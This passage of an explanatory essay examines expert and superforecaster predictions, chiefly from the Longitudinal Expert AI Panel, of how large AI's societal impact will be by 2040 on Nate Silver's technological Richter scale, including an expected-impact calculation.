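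Narayanan and Kapoor have said that breakthroughs in capability shouldn't change anyone's mind, which makes their view harder to test. But they do make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction failed, it would weaken their case. Their case would be challenged more directly if firms run almost entirely by AI displaced the established firms in an industry within a few years.

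### Could AI stay at 9?

Mowshowitz claims that a 9 can't last, but he assumes that AI would get there by becoming capable enough to build its successor. AI could also reach 9 through widespread use. The printing press is a 9 because of what people did with it over centuries. If every school, hospital and laboratory used models like GPT-6 for fifty years, the combined effect might well be ten times that of the internet, with humans still in charge.

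For AI to stay at 8, capability would have to stop rising before superintelligence, and Mowshowitz is right that this needs an explanation. Naam's diminishing returns could explain it, at least for a long time, and so could a political decision. In 2024 Mowshowitz called it a dim hope that humanity would choose not to build a level 10 AI, but by November 2026 he thought that laboratories or governments might limit the pace. Narayanan suggests regulating fully automated self-improvement because it could remove the human bottleneck that he thinks keeps people in control.

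Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of middle positions. They argue that their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, rest on causal theories that are hard to combine. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale". On Silver's scale, that would probably mean a 10 instead of an 8, with little chance of a 9. Silver gave more weight to the middle when he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. All five technologies he rated 9 have stayed at 9, which supports his view, though none of them could help design its own replacement, as AI might.

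## What expert panels forecast on the scale

Mowshowitz doubts that AI could stay at level 9 for long, and Narayanan and Kapoor also see little room between an 8 and a 10. But in spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI will be a 9 at the end of 2040, more than double the chance they gave to a 10.

These experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly once a month since June 2025.

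### Who answers

The first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew answers from 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers invited the kind of people policymakers would consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. For comparison, they also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Narayanan is one of the paper's 23 authors.

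Experts who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how excited each person already was about AI.

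### How LEAP changed the scale

Panellists divide 100 percent probability among levels 5 to 10 for AI's "net impact on human society" at the end of 2040. Leaving out levels 1 to 4 doesn't affect the answers, since AI passed them long ago, but some of the other changes to the scale could.

LEAP's organisers describe a 7 as the technology of the decade, an 8 as the technology of the century and a 9 as the technology of the millennium. Their label for an 8 sounds stricter than Silver's, which requires only a candidate for technology of the century. But they give both electricity and cars as examples of an 8, and those spread within a few decades of each other. They don't list the internet, so a panellist who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet has to guess whether to rate it an 8 or a 7, the level they give social media.

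The organisers add the Industrial Revolution at level 9, though Silver's book doesn't rate it. This probably pushes some answers up, because anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, as Silver does, has to choose 9.

The word "net" is another problem. Silver counts good and bad effects alike, but net impact normally means benefits minus harms, which would make it hard to justify rating nuclear weapons a 9. An AI that cured most diseases and also ended democracy would rank very high for Silver, but someone could argue that its net impact was close to zero. Most panellists probably read "net" as "overall", but a few of the low answers may come from people who expect large harms to cancel out large benefits.

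LEAP also sets a deadline, the end of 2040, which makes the high levels harder to reach than on Silver's scale, which has none. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and eighteen years later few American homes had electricity. ChatGPT will have been available for eighteen years at the end of 2040. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to match electricity eventually and still answer 7.

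### What the panel forecast

In the summer of 2025, the experts gave AI an average 63 percent chance of reaching level 8 or above, including a 32 percent chance of level 9 or above. They gave a 16 percent chance to level 6 or below, where Silver puts the VCR. The public gave lower chances of reaching the top levels, 43 percent for level 8 or above and 22 percent for level 9 or above, and the superforecasters fell in between. Silver's bearish case half a year earlier was a high 7, so the experts took seriously some outcomes lower than he thought even a sceptic would expect.

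The organisers repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Experts now put the probability of level 8 at 35 percent, level 9 at 24 percent and level 10 at 11 percent. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same, at 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. Experts still considered level 8 the most likely outcome, but the probability they gave to level 7 or below had fallen from 37 percent to 30 percent.

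Part of that change could come from different people answering, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times are a better guide. Among them, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of these experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent. The level superforecasters most often favoured rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

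Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About a quarter of participants shifted by more than a full level in nine months, 15 percent upwards and 11 percent downwards. If a level stands for a factor of ten, these participants changed their estimates more than tenfold, which suggests that many panellists are unsure of their answers.

In the same survey, the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the tasks in every desk job. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35 percent that experts gave to level 9 or above for 2040. The comparison is loose because the AGI figures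 are medians and the level 9 figure is an average. But it suggests that many experts think AI could match agriculture or the Industrial Revolution without being able to do every desk job, presumably through very wide use.

These appear to be the panel's latest forecasts on the TRS. The next survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risks, and the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) include no new TRS forecasts.

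### Disagreement about the present

In their written explanations, the panellists raised many of the same points that Mowshowitz and the normal-technology camp dispute. Those who gave high forecasts stressed that AI augments human intelligence, may surpass it and could improve itself. One thought AI might replace human labour in most fields and force societies to adopt a new economic model, which would make it a 9.

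Those who gave low forecasts mostly pointed to bottlenecks. One argued that speeding up some kinds of work with AI would make the slow parts matter more, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal costs far more when trade has grown enormously. Nobody knows in advance where all the slow parts are. Another noted that the internet took about 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and a further 10 or 15 to change people's lives. There were also doubts about whether AI would deliver things ordinary people want, such as cheaper healthcare.

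The panellists also disagreed about where AI already was in 2025. Murphy and colleagues found that low forecasters often put it at 5 or 6, as a sort of extension of the internet. Many high forecasters thought it had reached 7, and some argued for 8 in rich countries, because it was already affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education. Taken literally, a range from 5 to 8 is a thousandfold disagreement about the impact of a technology everyone could observe. Some of the spread in the 2040 forecasts must therefore come from differences in how people read the scale, which more information about AI's future wouldn't remove.

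### How much an 11 percent chance of a 10 matters

The panel's mean level of about 8, comparable to electricity, understates the impact it expects. Averaging levels on a logarithmic scale means averaging exponents, which gives little weight to the largest outcomes. The institute doesn't publish an expected impact, but its 2026 probabilities for experts are enough for a rough calculation. The table assumes that each level has ten times the impact of the one below and sets the impact of a level 8 technology at 1.

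| Level | Probability | Impact | Probability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | at most 0.1 | at most 0.03 |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 |

The expected impact is about 13.8 times that of a level 8 technology, or about level 9.1. About 80 percent of it comes from the 11 percent chance of a 10. An 8, the outcome the experts consider most likely, contributes less than 3 percent.

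The result depends on the size of the steps, which nobody has measured. If each level had only three times the impact of the one below, level 10 would still account for almost half of the total. If the steps near the top are larger than tenfold, as seems likely from Silver's examples, its share would be above 80 percent.

A small change in the probability of a 10 therefore matters more than a large change at lower levels. The experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. That difference adds about seven times as much expected impact as the experts' entire 35 percent at level 8. Few people can reliably distinguish probabilities that close, so the 9.1 is a reason to take the top of the scale seriously but is too imprecise to plan around.

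Expected impact in this sense also doesn't measure whether the change is good. Under Silver's even odds, an 11 percent chance of a 10 would include a 5.5 percent chance of a very bad one by 2040. The panel seems more hopeful. In its survey on catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. But a very bad 10 might not kill that many people, since humans could lose control of their future and survive.

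### The panel against the historical record

Silver's rarity rule implies much lower odds than the panel gave. If each level is a tenth as common as the one below, a technology known to be at least a 7 has a 10 percent chance of being at least an 8 and a 1 percent chance of being at least a 9. In 2026, LEAP's experts put those chances for AI at 70 percent and 35 percent, even though their forecasts ran only to 2040 and did not assume that AI would be at least a 7.

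Much of the gap at level 8 disappears if we assume a higher minimum level for AI. Suppose AI is certain to reach at least 7.8, which is one way to read Silver's "high 7", and that the rule also applies to fractional levels. The chance of at least an 8 is then about 63 percent, close to the panel's figure. The chance of at least a 9 rises only to about 6 percent, so this assumption doesn't explain the experts' 35 percent.

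To move from 6 percent to 35 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that is about eight times as likely in a world where AI is heading for a 9 as in one where it isn't. Some of AI's most celebrated features don't provide that evidence, because lower-ranked technologies share them. Electricity and the internet, which are 8s, are also useful in almost every field, and social media, which is a 7, also spread quickly.

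AI can do intellectual work, including research on its own successors. No earlier technology could, so past inventions can't show how much this ability should count. A factor of eight doesn't seem excessive for something so unusual, but this reasoning concerns capability, while the panel was forecasting impact within about fifteen years. The rarity rule is also an unreliable starting point, since technologies rated 8 have recently arrived much more often than once a century.

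Even if experts overrate the subject they work on, that can't explain much of the gap. The superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their accuracy on other topics, gave a 65.5 percent probability to level 8 or above and 31.5 percent to level 9 or above.

### A question that nobody will score

LEAP's organisers won't declare a correct answer to the TRS question, because they consider it "inherently subjective". For most of their other questions, they plan to compare the forecasts with data and pay prizes for accuracy, but for this one they pay for the most thoughtful explanations. They could have asked the panel to vote on AI's level in 2040, as their AGI question does, but without a unit of impact the vote would only record what experts thought in 2040.

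Nobody will be able to show that the experts' 11 percent was too high or too low, which is a problem because it accounts for most of the expected impact. The answers are more useful for tracking changes of opinion. Each panellist probably interprets "net" and "technology of the century" in much the same way each year, so a rise of 0.2 among the same people is more reliable than the 8.06 itself. Comparisons between experts and the public are less reliable, because the two groups may understand the levels differently.

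The panel's record on questions with clear answers gives some indirect evidence of how reliable its forecasts on the scale are. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. Some panellists had given low odds partly because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, but many doubted that the current kind of AI could do such mathematics.

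In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when he checked a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

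These misses are not a clear reason to raise the panel's TRS forecasts, because they mostly concern capability, and a panellist who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about how slowly offices and hospitals change. LEAP's questions on adoption will be a fairer test. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. If the true share is far higher, the panel was probably too cautious about AI's impact as well as its capabilities.
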